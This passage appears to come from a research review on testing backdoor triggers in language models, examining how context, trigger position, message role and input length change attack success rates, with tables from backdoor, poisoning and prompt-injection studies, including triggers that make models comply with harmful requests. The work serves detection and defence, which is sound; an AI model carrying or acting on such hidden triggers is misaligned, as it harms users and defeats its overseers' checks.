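R1's rate of vulnerable code was 1.8% in *SecDrift*, 19% in CrowdStrike's test and 85% in the attempted replication. The tasks and the definition of "vulnerable" affect this rate more than any trigger in these studies. For ordinary industry wording, *SecDrift* found a change of only 2.7 points across its models, which was not significant.

Tests of later models have found larger effects, though these also come from companies with something to sell. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found about 130% more vulnerabilities in Qwen3-Coder's code when the user appeared to work for the US government than when the user was neutral. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases, a fourth showed none, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the government. Mentioning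 a government agency may be a good reason to take more care, so the expected effect isn't necessarily zero. Booz Allen calls its findings a snapshot from a single experiment.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Both of these contexts are loaded, so the figure can't show whether the model wrote less secure code for the American contractor or more secure code for the Chinese one. Comparing the US contractor with a neutral customer helps to settle this. When the prompt asked for secure code, the US contractor's applications were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral customer's. Luria's company, Hirundo, offers a modified version of the model.

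### No context is inert

Even a neutral customer or a bare question is only one of many possible contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has better "vibes". In the neutral version, the prompt contained only the question. In the others, the model made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

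The researchers used 15 countries and six traits, and asked each question 20 times in each framing. For each trait, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of framings. In Llama-3.3-70B, 22 of the 60 comparisons (37%) were significant. When they only paraphrased the prompts, 3 of 30 (10%) were significant, and when they changed the randomness of the model's sampling, 8 of 150 (5%) were. At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce about 5%. Rewording a context a few times is therefore a poor test of whether a result holds in other contexts.

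These percentages count detectable differences, not their size. To estimate how much one outcome was worth relative to another, Trhlik and colleagues ran a second experiment with 50 outcomes, including money gained and deaths averted. For the median pair, a model's highest ratio across the five framings was 2.47 times its lowest. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This roughly fits the log-odds example, because a moderate shift can change a close choice but not a nearly certain one.

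All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global North with the neutral framing (the bare question) than they did on average across framings. The bare question also led to formal, essay-like reasoning. A trigger effect measured from a neutral baseline is therefore relative to that particular context.

Adding a single sentence can also change the result. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put one sentence before factual questions such as which country Tokyo is in. The sentence was a true statement about something else ("Paris is part of France"), a false one about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France"), or the model's own earlier answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and for their instruction-tuned versions.

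| Sentence before the question | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Gemma-2-9B, base | Gemma-2-9B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 79.2 | 57.0 | 80.8 |
| True, about something else | 44.7 | 73.0 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| False, about the same subject | 22.4 | 55.3 | 29.3 | 69.0 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 75.4 | 80.8 | 57.6 | 53.2 |

The fall from 79.4% to 22.4% is large, but it occurred in a base model, and the false sentence contained a wrong answer that the model could copy. The sentence about Paris is a better test of whether a seemingly irrelevant addition matters. It lowered the base Llama's score by 35 points and the tuned Llama's by only 6, while a tuned Mistral model scored slightly higher with it. An irrelevant sentence may therefore have only a small effect on chat models, but an experimenter can't assume it has none.

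Liu and Chu attribute much of this to entrainment, a tendency to repeat what is in the prompt. In both versions of Llama, a sentence's words became about eight times as probable on average when the sentence appeared before the question. A trigger phrase presumably has the same effect, so a clean model might show a little of the planted behaviour if that behaviour involves repeating some of the trigger's words.

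### Choosing the context for a test

A neutral context makes a trigger's effect easier to isolate because little else in the context can explain the behaviour. If a model refuses none of 100 requests about soup, then refuses 40 of them once a string is added, the string is the most likely cause. The cause is less certain in a loaded context, because the context's own words may contribute to the behaviour.

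A very low baseline makes weak triggers hard to see, however. If the baseline is 0.01%, even a push of 3 raises it only to 0.2%, and 100 runs with the trigger would show nothing 82% of the time. For a small push d, the gain is approximately

gain ≈ d × p × (1 − p),

and the number of runs needed to detect it is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. Detecting the same small push takes about 25 times as many runs at a baseline of 1% as at 50%. The most sensitive contexts are therefore those in which the model is undecided, such as borderline requests that it refuses about half the time. A trigger that shows no effect on soup recipes may have a clear effect there.

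Loaded contexts are also closer to how people use models. Real system messages name customers, set rules and describe sensitive work, so CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding assistants in the environment where they will use them. A test that leaves out these details could miss a trigger that only has an effect when they are present.

It is hard to tell whether a loaded context revealed the trigger's effect or produced the behaviour itself. In one of gersonkroiz's tests, R1 kept solving programming problems for a fictional company that promoted Falun Gong, and started to refuse only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The extra sentence could have revealed a hidden sensitivity to Falun Gong, or R1 could refuse to help any terrorist group. Running the same prompt with another organisation's name in place of Falun Gong would help distinguish these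 explanations.

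## Does the effect hold when the trigger is moved within the text?

A planted trigger usually keeps some of its effect when it is moved, but the effect can be much weaker. In one experiment, a phrase made a model call 99% of negative film reviews positive when it came at the end of the review, but only 42% when it came after the tenth word. With other backdoors, moving the trigger makes little difference. Most of the experiments described so far can't show how much position matters, because the trigger was in the same place in training and in testing.

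### Training at one position and testing at another

To find out, an experimenter can train several models that differ only in where the trigger appears in the poisoned examples, then test each model with the trigger at every position. The results form a table with a row for each training position and a column for each test position. The diagonal cells, where the two positions match, show whether each model learned the backdoor at all, and the other cells show whether it generalises to other positions.

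*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* contains such a table for FLAN-T5-small, which has only 80 million parameters. The researchers trained it on SST2, a set of short film reviews, each followed by the question "Is this review positive or negative?" They inserted the phrase "tell me seriously" into 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels unchanged, so the model could learn to associate the phrase with positive reviews. The table gives the ASR, which here is the percentage of negative reviews containing the phrase that the model classifies as positive. The last row is for a model trained on unpoisoned reviews.

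| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at a random place | Tested after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2 | 67.9 | 35.2 | 42.1 |
| Start | 91.6 | 93.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Random place | 69.9 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| After the tenth word | 96.6 | 95.7 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| No poisoning | 9.9 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 10.2 |

The phrase's position makes almost no difference to the unpoisoned model, so the large differences in the other rows come from the backdoor. Oddly, the model trained with the phrase after the tenth word reacted more strongly to it at the start or end of the text than in its training position.

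The researchers conclude that training with the trigger at random positions gives lower attack success rates (ASR) and weaker transfer. The model trained this way did have lower rates when the trigger was at the start or end, and its backdoor transferred poorly to other sets of reviews. Although this backdoor was weak, it depended little on position. Moving the trigger on SST2 changed the model's ASR by only about six points, less than for any other model.

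Some models learn the backdoor better than others, and some places are easier for all of them. To remove both influences, one can compare two positions, A and B, in four cells. If A→B is the ASR after training at A and testing at B, then

advantage of matching = ½ × [(A→A) + (B→B) − (A→B) − (B→A)].

For the end and the tenth word, this is ½ × (99.2 + 84.9 − 42.1 − 96.6), or about 23 percentage points. Matching the training position therefore helped, even though the tenth-word model did better at the end. The figure is approximate because several of the rates are close to 100%.

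Position mattered more in longer texts. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, the model trained with the phrase at the end had an ASR of 72.9% when the phrase was at the end and 14.1% when it came after the tenth word. The unpoisoned model classified 6.7% of the reviews as positive in either case, so the trigger effect fell from 66 percentage points to 7. The fall may be steeper because the tenth word is much further from the end in a long review than in a short text, but the model had also never trained on full-length reviews.

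These results come from an old model design that reads the whole review in both directions, while most chat models process text from left to right. Each row describes a single trained model, and Lelle's results varied widely with the random seed, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

### Was the trigger out of place?

The researchers suggest that the phrase worked less well inside the text because it interrupted a sentence. To test this, they moved it to the next sentence boundary after the chosen place. On SST2, the attack success rate rose from 63.8% to 97.4% when the chosen place was random, and from 84.9% to 98.9% when it was the tenth word.

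This support is weaker than it looks. SST2 items are mostly single sentences, so moving the trigger to the next sentence boundary usually put it at the end of the review, where it already worked best.

Results were mixed for longer reviews, which have sentence boundaries in the middle. With the tenth-word rule, moving the phrase to a boundary lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 40.6% to 32.0% on IMDB, and also lowered it on restaurant and product reviews. With random places, the same move raised the ASR on all three sets, for example from 16.8% to 23.1% on IMDB.

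However, the original tenth-word model may be the wrong comparison. If the boundary rule put the phrase at the end of nearly every SST2 training review, the new model resembles the one trained with the phrase at the end. That model scored 14.1% on IMDB when the phrase came mid-sentence after the tenth word, below the 32.0% at a nearby boundary. The gap was similar on restaurant reviews (11.0% and 31.2%) and product reviews (9.4% and 30.3%). The explanation may therefore be partly right, but a proper test would use one model and compare boundaries with mid-sentence positions equally far from the end.

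### Rules and examples in the prompt

A trigger's position can matter even when the prompt states a rule that applies wherever the trigger appears. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* tested rules of the form "if the sentence contains 'cf', choose this label". On product reviews averaging 92 words, the model Mixtral chose the label named in the rule 68.4% of the time with "cf" at the end of the review and 48.6% with it at the start. Random guessing among the six labels would choose that label 16.7% of the time.

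Five of the six models did worst with the trigger in the middle. The researchers connect this to a known tendency of language models to neglect the middle of long inputs. *BadTemplate* (2026) likewise found that a rule in the chat template worked best with the trigger at the end and worst with it in the middle.

With "cf" at the start of the text, the stronger models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku) already chose the planted label between 98.7% and 100% of the time, so moving the trigger could raise that rate only slightly.

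Placing the rule closer to the trigger did not always raise the attack success rate (ASR) either. When the researchers moved the rule from before the worked examples to after them, which put it nearer to the review containing the trigger, Mistral's ASR fell from 91.6% to 51.6%.

A prompt can also teach a trigger through examples, without stating a rule. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 example questions with worked solutions. Some of the questions ended with a small face made of punctuation marks, and in the maths examples, the solutions to those questions multiplied the correct answer by 2.1. The researchers then put the face in a new question and checked whether GPT-4 also multiplied its answer by 2.1, or made an equivalent change in other tasks.

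The table shows the ASR in percent. In the two columns for a moved trigger, each task has 100 questions, and the examples still have the face at the end. In the last column, the face is in the middle of both the examples and the new question.

| Task | End in both | Moved to the middle | Moved to the beginning | Middle in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 97.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 65.9 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 95.6 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 88.9 |
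| MATH (maths) | 82.4 | 46.0 | 75.0 | 89.8 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 99.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter (joining last letters) | 92.6 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 87.7 |

Moving the trigger had a large effect only in the maths tasks. On GSM8K, the ASR fell by 91 points when the trigger moved to the middle of the new question alone, but by only 31 when it moved in the examples too. So about 60 points of the loss came from the mismatch between the examples and the question, rather than from the middle position itself. On MATH, the middle gave a higher ASR than the end when the examples matched.

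The mismatch may have mattered because the examples fit two rules equally well, one for questions that *contain* the face and another for questions that *end* with it. It is less clear why GPT-4 would follow the narrower rule only in maths. The share of poisoned examples can't explain the difference, because it was similar for GSM8K (4 of 8) and CSQA (3 of 7).

How successes are counted can also hide an effect of position. Xiang and colleagues count a reply as a success if it contains the planted reasoning step, even if it doesn't reach the attacker's answer. On CSQA, the attack success rate stayed at 99% when the trigger was moved to the middle, but the share of replies with the attacker's answer fell from 87.4% to 22%.

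### Newer results on planted triggers

Some recent backdoors depend much less on position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with the trigger at the start, in the middle and at the end of harmful requests. The ASR was nearly the same in all three places. However, other trigger words also made the models comply, much as random tokens had in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues. If a model reacts to many kinds of added text, it is less surprising that the trigger's position hardly matters.

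Fogel and colleagues provide better evidence of a specific trigger working in different positions, though only in their tiny tool-choosing model. The attack success rate was 96.6% with the trigger in its training position, 93.8% after a shift left and 95.1% after a shift right. Reversing the order of the trigger's tokens reduced the rate to 0.1%. The trigger therefore had to keep its token order but not its original position.

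In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), by contrast, the effect weakened when the trigger was moved. The models had been through training meant to make them forget certain material, and a trigger at the start of the input brought the knowledge back. Putting three to seven irrelevant tokens in front of the trigger steadily weakened its effect. The researchers connect this to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first ones, that receive an unusually large share of a model's attention. They say the trigger works only when it lines up with these sinks.

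There is no general answer for planted triggers. The 2024 results for FLAN-T5 do not show that every backdoor weakens when its trigger moves, and testing a trigger at the start, middle and end of one kind of request does not prove that a backdoor works wherever its trigger appears.

### What else changes when the trigger moves

Even in an otherwise identical text, moving the trigger changes several other things:

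- **Distance to the output.** A trigger at the end is close to the first token of the answer, while one at the start may be hundreds of tokens away.
- **Neighbouring words.** The trigger may interrupt a sentence or separate a noun from its adjective.
- **Token boundaries.** The tokenizer may split the trigger differently in its new surroundings.
- **Total length.** This stays the same if the trigger moves within a text, apart from changes in how the tokenizer splits it. But it grows if the experimenter pushes the trigger along by adding words in front of it, as in *Forgetting to Forget*.

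Long inputs add another problem, because software that cuts them at the front can delete an early trigger before it reaches the model.

### When length itself is the trigger

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, show that input length alone can set off a backdoor. They trained models to sort news articles by topic, but to answer "World" whenever the input had at least 90 tokens. Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, answered "World" for 99.5% of the inputs that met this condition. Because no particular word triggered the answer, the researchers could test what the model used as a sign of length.

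Gemma gives each token a position number and encodes it with rotary position embedding, which rotates the token's internal values by an angle proportional to that number. When the model compares tokens at positions m and n, the result depends on the tokens and on m − n.

Adding 40 to every number leaves the differences unchanged, because (m + 40) − (n + 40) = m − n, but doubling every number doubles them, because 2m − 2n = 2(m − n). Wen and colleagues could therefore change the distances that the model computes without changing the text.

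A second test added 50 dummy tokens that the model's attention ignored. This doubled the length of the input without changing how much text the model used. The table shows how often the backdoored model answered "World".

| Input | Change | "World" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30–60 tokens | None | 24.2 |
| 30–60 tokens | 40 or 80 added to every position number | 24.2 |
| 30–60 tokens | Position numbers doubled | 81.7 |
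| 30–60 tokens | Position numbers tripled | 100 |
| At least 95 tokens | None | 100 |
| 50 tokens | None | 26.7 |
| 50 tokens | 50 ignored tokens added before or after | 26.7 |
| 100 tokens | None | 100 |

The 24.2% is how often "World" is the right answer for these articles. The wording of the short inputs stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the rise to 100%. The ignored tokens rule out physical length as the cause. The remaining explanation is that the model responds to the distances between the tokens it attends to.

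The result for adding 40 or 80 to every position is less informative than it looks, because Gemma encodes position in a way that makes such a shift have almost no effect on the model's computation. The result also doesn't rule out that a model can detect the start of a text. The first token shifts with the others, so a trigger's distance from it stays the same, and a model could still use that distance.

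Stretching the numbers also moves neighbouring tokens two or three steps apart, which never happens in normal text. If only the largest distance mattered, and the inputs were evenly spread between 30 and 60 tokens, doubling would push just under half of them past the threshold. Adding the articles that are "World" anyway gives an expected rate of about 61%, compared with the measured 81.7%. Part of the gap may arise because the threshold is not sharp. Another backdoor by the same team was meant to reveal the system message at 64 tokens, but 15% of inputs already triggered it at 60, and the rate reached 100% only at 67. Running a clean model with stretched numbers would show whether the stretching itself favours "World".

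In a third test, Wen and colleagues examined whether information about length survives inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to tell long inputs from short ones using the internal values at the last token. In the backdoored model, the classifiers ranked every long input above every short one in all layers. In a clean model, the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one long and one short input fell to 90% by the final layer. Fine-tuning therefore preserved length information that normally fades, though this test alone can't show that the model used it.

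Word triggers can depend on input length, although these results don't show that ordinary ones do. The team also planted a backdoor that required both "cf" at the start and a minimum length. In the final version, "cf" had almost no effect in shorter inputs. Someone who tested this model by adding text after "cf" would see the trigger start to work as it got further from the output, and might wrongly conclude that distance strengthens it.

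### Controls for a position test

The most useful control is again an ordinary word with as many tokens as the trigger, this time in each position tested. It should fit the sentence about as well or badly as the trigger does. The trigger effect at position k is then

Δ(k) = P(behaviour | trigger at k) − P(behaviour | ordinary word at k).

To remove the effects of interrupting the sentence and lengthening the input, one can put an ordinary word in the same position and subtract its effect from the trigger's. Averaging over several ordinary words is safer than using one. Running the same inputs through a clean model shows whether the trigger is disruptive in certain positions even without a backdoor.

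The experimenter also needs to vary the text before and after the trigger separately. In a text of fixed length, every token added before the trigger is one fewer after it, so distance from the start and distance to the output can't be told apart. Four versions of the input solve this:

| Tokens before the trigger | Tokens after the trigger | Total without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
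| 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 200 | 20 | 220 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 |

If only distance to the output matters, the two versions with 20 tokens after the trigger should give the same effect. If only distance from the start matters, the two with 20 tokens before it should. If only total length matters, the two versions with 220 tokens should give the same effect, even though the trigger is near the start of one and near the end of the other. The added text should be unrelated to the behaviour being measured and should vary between runs; otherwise its content could cause any difference between versions.

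Each version should include trigger positions at sentence boundaries and in mid-sentence, and the experimenter should check the final tokens to confirm that the trigger is present and that the tokenizer split it the same way everywhere. With an open model, the experimenter can also change the position numbers while keeping the text fixed, as Wen's team did. If adding words before a trigger weakens it but increasing the distances between position numbers does not, the added words themselves are the more likely cause.

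## Does it matter whether the system, the user, the model or a tool supplies the trigger?

The role label on a piece of text can change what a model does with it, as experiments with wrong claims and ordinary instructions show. It is much less clear whether the label also changes the effect of a planted trigger, because researchers have usually tested each trigger in only one role. (The speaker-activated backdoors that Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) describe in *You Are the Trigger* are a separate matter, because they respond to a particular person's voice in a recording, not to a role label.)

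### Why role is hard to isolate

In an ordinary conversation, moving a trigger to a different role also changes its position. The system message normally comes first, so a trigger there is near the start of the input and may be far from the reply. The user's latest message is near the end. Tool output has its own format, often structured data, and usually follows a request from the model. The agents in *SilentCall* reacted to the year in the system message, but this could have been because of its role or because it was near the start of the input.

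Some models also lack some of these roles. Gemma's template puts the system message into the user's turn, so comparing "system" and "user" triggers in Gemma compares two positions in the same role. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that Gemma 3 has no tool role either, and treated their tool test as not applicable to it. Also, some triggers in tool output never reach the model.

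### Changing only the role markers

One solution is to put the trigger at the boundary between the system message and the user's message. In both versions of the prompt, the text consists of the system's instructions, the trigger and the user's request, in that order. The trigger ends the system message in one version and opens the user's message in the other. Its distance to the reply changes only by the few tokens that mark the boundary.

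This works only for neighbouring roles. To compare all four, an experimenter can keep a whole message in the same place in the conversation and change its label. If one label takes more tokens than another, the experimenter can add neutral filler earlier in the text to equalise the length. But some templates don't allow a mid-conversation system message or an unrequested tool result, so the model may receive a format it never saw in training.

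The role label can also change how often the model shows the behaviour without the trigger, so each role needs its own control with an ordinary word in place of the trigger, just as each position does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model shows the behaviour 60% of the time with the trigger in a tool message and 35% with an ordinary word there. In a user message, the rates are 50% and 5%. The trigger effect is larger in the user message, at 45 percentage points compared with 25, even though the behaviour is more frequent with the trigger in the tool message.

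Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a boundary test of this kind in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, but with an explicit instruction instead of a planted trigger. The system message told GPT-3.5 when to refuse, and the user then asked for something it should refuse. Between the two, the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the requests when this sentence was at the start of the user's message, but 74% when it was at the end of the system message. The role label therefore changed the refusal rate by 26 percentage points with almost everything else fixed.

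A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to give system instructions priority refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence had the system label and 99.8% when it did not. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training taught the model to recognise suspicious phrases, whoever wrote them. That is plausible, because a model that gave the system priority should have obeyed the sentence when it had the system label. However, refusal rates this close to 100% obscure some of the difference between the labels. The model complied four times as often with the system label (0.8% against 0.2%), although both rates are tiny.

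### The same wrong claim under four labels

Chen and colleagues compared more roles. They inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they repeated exactly the same claim in a user message, a tool response or a system message that presented it as memory. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Each figure comes from 30 tasks.

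| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User | Tool | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 100 |

No role was strongest in every case. With Llama, the system label worked best for arithmetic and the user label for logic, while the tool label had almost no effect on arithmetic. With Phi-4, all three external labels gave similar results. Both models date from 2024. With 30 tasks, a gap of ten points could easily be chance, but the gap between 3.3% and 86.7% is too large for chance to explain.

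Besides having a different label, the first column contains only one copy of the claim. To check whether repetition explained the difference, the researchers also repeated the claim at the same place inside the model's own reasoning. This raised the rate by only 6.7 points, while the system label had an effect of 46.7 points in the matched comparison, so repetition alone explains little of the increase.

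Another control shows that punctuation can produce much of an apparent role effect. Qwen identified the error 16.7% of the time with no second copy, 33.3% with a copy in square brackets and 40% with a copy in tags that named no role. With the system label, the rate rose to 70%. The role doesn't account for all of that last 30-point increase, because the wrapper's wording changed too. The effect was weaker when the researchers kept the system role but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word.

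The rest of the context also mattered. In a related test, Qwen adopted a wrong claim from system memory in 3.3% of cases. The rate rose to 70% when the prompt included an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A role effect measured under one instruction may therefore not hold under another.

### Do models learn roles or shortcuts?

A model could seem to understand roles while relying on something that usually accompanies them. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the system message as the task and the user message as data. For example, if the system message asked for a classification and the user message was a question, the model had to classify the question rather than answer it. After training on about 2,300 examples, the model resisted 33% of one set of user messages designed to hijack the task, up from 4%.

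The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Most of the model's answers stayed the same, though they should have changed if it had learned the roles. It had apparently learned to treat certain tasks, such as grammar checks, as instructions wherever they appear. When the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, resistance to the hijacking attempts rose to 72%.

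The model still relied on a different shortcut, the position of the instruction. In one test, the system message instructed the model to check for a password and answer yes or no, while the user's message was written to make it say another word. The model resisted the user's message 100% of the time when the password instruction came first, but less than 50% of the time when the researchers put harmless general instructions before it in the system message.

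To test whether the meaning of the extra instructions had distracted the model, the team replaced them with tokens with almost no meaning. In a further test, they left the text unchanged and increased only the position numbers of the password instruction. The model again became less likely to treat the password instruction as an instruction the farther it was from the start.

So this model partly used closeness to the start of the input as a stand-in for the system role. A backdoor whose training examples always have the trigger in the system message could depend on the same shortcut. It might then fail when the trigger comes late in a long system message, or activate when the trigger is in the first line of an input with no system message. Wang and colleagues propose training with a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages, to show the model more clearly where one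 role ends.

A model can also infer a text's role from its writing style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes classifiers trained to predict, from a model's activations, which role the model assigns to a text. The researchers trained them on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only from the labels. When style and label conflicted in later tests, style had more influence on the model's internal representation. A trigger sentence that reads like a user's request may therefore act like user text even inside a tool's output, so a role test should keep the style constant as well as the trigger.

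Models also differ in how much the assistant label sets a text apart. In twelve of the models in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), the model's own messages typically differed from user and system messages less than half as much as those differed from each other. A result about the assistant role in one model may therefore not apply to another.

### Moving the rule instead of the trigger

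*BadTemplate* tests the effect of changing which role supplies the rule about the trigger, but not the trigger itself. The rule tells the model which label to choose when the trigger "cf" appears, and it is in the system message in one version and in the user's turn in the other. In both versions, "cf" is in the text that the user asks the model to classify. Llama-3.1-70B followed the rule more often when it was in the system message, on all five datasets.

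The researchers attribute this to the higher priority of system messages. Position could also explain part of it, because the system message comes before the user's text. In the same study, the rule worked better at the beginning of the system message than at its end, again on all five datasets, although it had the system role in both places. This fits the preference for early instructions that Wang and colleagues found.

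The model in this experiment was not trained to react to "cf", so the result shows how well it follows a written rule. With a trained backdoor, the prompt contains no such rule to move, and changing the role could have quite a different effect.

### A trigger in the model's own answer

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor whose trigger, the word "dormant", appears in the assistant's role. The user first asked a harmless question that did not contain the word but was likely to bring it into the answer, then made a harmful request in the next message. The backdoored model was meant to comply if its earlier answer contained "dormant" and refuse otherwise.

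The test had three sets of two-turn conversations, and in all of them the model wrote its first answer itself:

- **A question likely to produce the word, then a harmful request.** The researchers divided these conversations according to whether "dormant" actually appeared in the first answer.
- **A question likely to produce the word, then a harmless request.** This checked whether the word caused harmful replies to ordinary requests.
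- **An ordinary first message, then a harmful request.** This checked whether the model still refused after a normal exchange.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, for the versions with the fewest poisoned examples (5% of the training data).

| Model | "Dormant" in the first answer | Same kind of question, no "dormant" | Ordinary first message |
|---|---|---|---|
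| Llama 2 7B | 93.8 | 11.1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 17.3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8 | 0 | 0 |

With more poisoned examples, the rates after "dormant" ranged from 88% to 100%. When the requests were harmless, a judge model found no harmful content in 97% to 100% of the conversations that contained the word.

The word "dormant" clearly made a large difference, but the samples are small. The published percentages correspond to 100 conversations per set, and the word appeared in only 25 of Gemma's. Gemma also failed to refuse 13 of the 75 harmful requests that followed an answer without the word, compared with one of 100 after an ordinary first message. Something else in those conversations, such as the topic or a related word like "inactive", seems to have sometimes triggered the backdoor.

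The conversations in the first two columns are not minimal pairs either, because whether the word appeared depended on the model's own output. The questions that led the model to use "dormant" may have differed from those that didn't. The study also reports no success rate for the original models in these conversations, though their refusal rates were presumably high.

Zhang and colleagues describe the backdoor as firing only when the model itself has produced the word "dormant". Their experiment can't establish this, because no condition put the word in the user's turn. The users' opening questions in the poisoned training examples never contained it either, so a model that had learned to react to "dormant" anywhere in the conversation could have produced the same results. The training also didn't distinguish the model's own writing from other text with the assistant label, because the researchers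 supplied the answers.

One of their internal measurements does use minimal pairs. They gave the poisoned Llama 2 100 pairs of conversations, each with a first answer already written for the model and then a harmful request. The two conversations in a pair differed only in whether that answer contained "serene" or "dormant". They measured how strongly the model's internal values pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The value was lower with "dormant" in 95 of the 100 pairs, averaging 67.9 compared with 71.0 for "serene". The word therefore affected this measurement even though the model had not written it in that conversation. Running the same pairs through an unpoisoned Llama 2 would show how much of the difference comes from the ordinary meanings of the two words.

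Three further conditions would test whether the effect depends on the word "dormant" or on who supplies it. The experimenter could put the word in the user's opening question, put it in the harmful request, or keep it in an answer that has the assistant label but was written by someone else. If all three worked as well as the original, the word would be the trigger regardless of who wrote it. This matters for defences because a filter that checks only what users write can't find a trigger in the model's own earlier reply.

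### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

If a trigger has less effect in one role, the model may have failed to detect it there, or may have detected it and not acted on it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured detection and action separately in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in agents based on Qwen3-8B. Every agent had the same system message, which included the user's location and internet address. Some triggers were a change to just one of these fields, such as setting the location to Reykjavik. Others were a user request rewritten in another language or in a formal style, with both fields unchanged.

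The field triggers are good minimal pairs in the system role. The language triggers are less controlled, because translation changes every word of the request. After training, both kinds worked nearly 100% of the time and almost never fired by accident. These results can't show whether the role matters, because the researchers never put the location in the user's message, and a field trigger and a language trigger differ in more than their role.

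The team trained each backdoored agent to write a fixed phrase when the trigger was present, such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the harmful action. The recognition score is the share of triggered inputs on which the phrase appears, while the ASR counts only the action. If the agent never acts without recognising the trigger, then

ASR = P(recognised | trigger) × P(action | recognised, trigger).

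Suppose, with invented figures, that the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 90% to 9% when a trigger moves from the system message to a tool's output. The agent may now recognise the trigger only 10% of the time and act in 90% of those cases, or it may recognise the trigger every time and act in 9% of cases. Both give an ASR of 9%, but in the second case the agent still recognises the trigger, and a different instruction might restore the action.

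A model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. The researchers trained some agents further to name the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the user's task. In all three models they checked, recognition stayed at 100% while the harmful action almost disappeared, though the training was designed to produce this separation.

A less deliberate example came from planting a second backdoor on top of the first. In 19 cases, the original trigger then caused the new backdoor's action, which the team defined as the original action occurring on at most 15% of triggered inputs and the new one on more than 15%. An experimenter who measured only the original action could have concluded that the trigger no longer worked.

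A model with a low recognition score may still detect the trigger, because further training can remove the phrase without removing whatever detects the trigger. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this detection with a method that translates a model's internal values into the words they make more likely. In one agent that no longer misbehaved, words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in some layers. But such words were also prominent in the original backdoored agent when the internet address was harmless, so their presence alone is weak evidence that the agent had recognised the trigger.

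### Which roles have researchers compared?

The direct comparisons so far concern other kinds of text, not planted triggers.

| Text that changed role | Roles compared | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to ignore constraints (Wang and colleagues) | System and user | Almost nothing |
| A wrong claim (Chen and colleagues) | System, user, assistant and tool | The wrapper's wording and, in most comparisons with the assistant role, the number of copies |
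| A rule about a trigger (*BadTemplate*) | System and user | The rule's position |
| A planted trigger | None | Not applicable |

For a planted trigger, all six comparisons between pairs of roles are still unresolved. The boundary test could compare system and user without new training. For agents, comparing user and tool is probably more urgent, because web pages and documents written by strangers reach the model as tool output, while many backdoor tests on chat models put the trigger in the user's message.

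## Does the trigger still work in another script or language?

A planted trigger often keeps working when the text around it is in another language, and some triggers work even in translation. It is much less clear whether a trigger survives a change of script alone. Many "cross-lingual" experiments leave the trigger exactly as it was and translate only the surrounding text, so they test a new context and not a new form of the trigger. For example, putting "cf" in a Hindi sentence changes the script around the trigger, while spelling "cf" in Hindi's Devanagari letters changes the script of the trigger itself. A trigger could survive either change and fail the other. (A user's language can also be the trigger, as in the agents that Huang, Puri and colleagues built, but then there is no string to respell.)

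### One word in four variants

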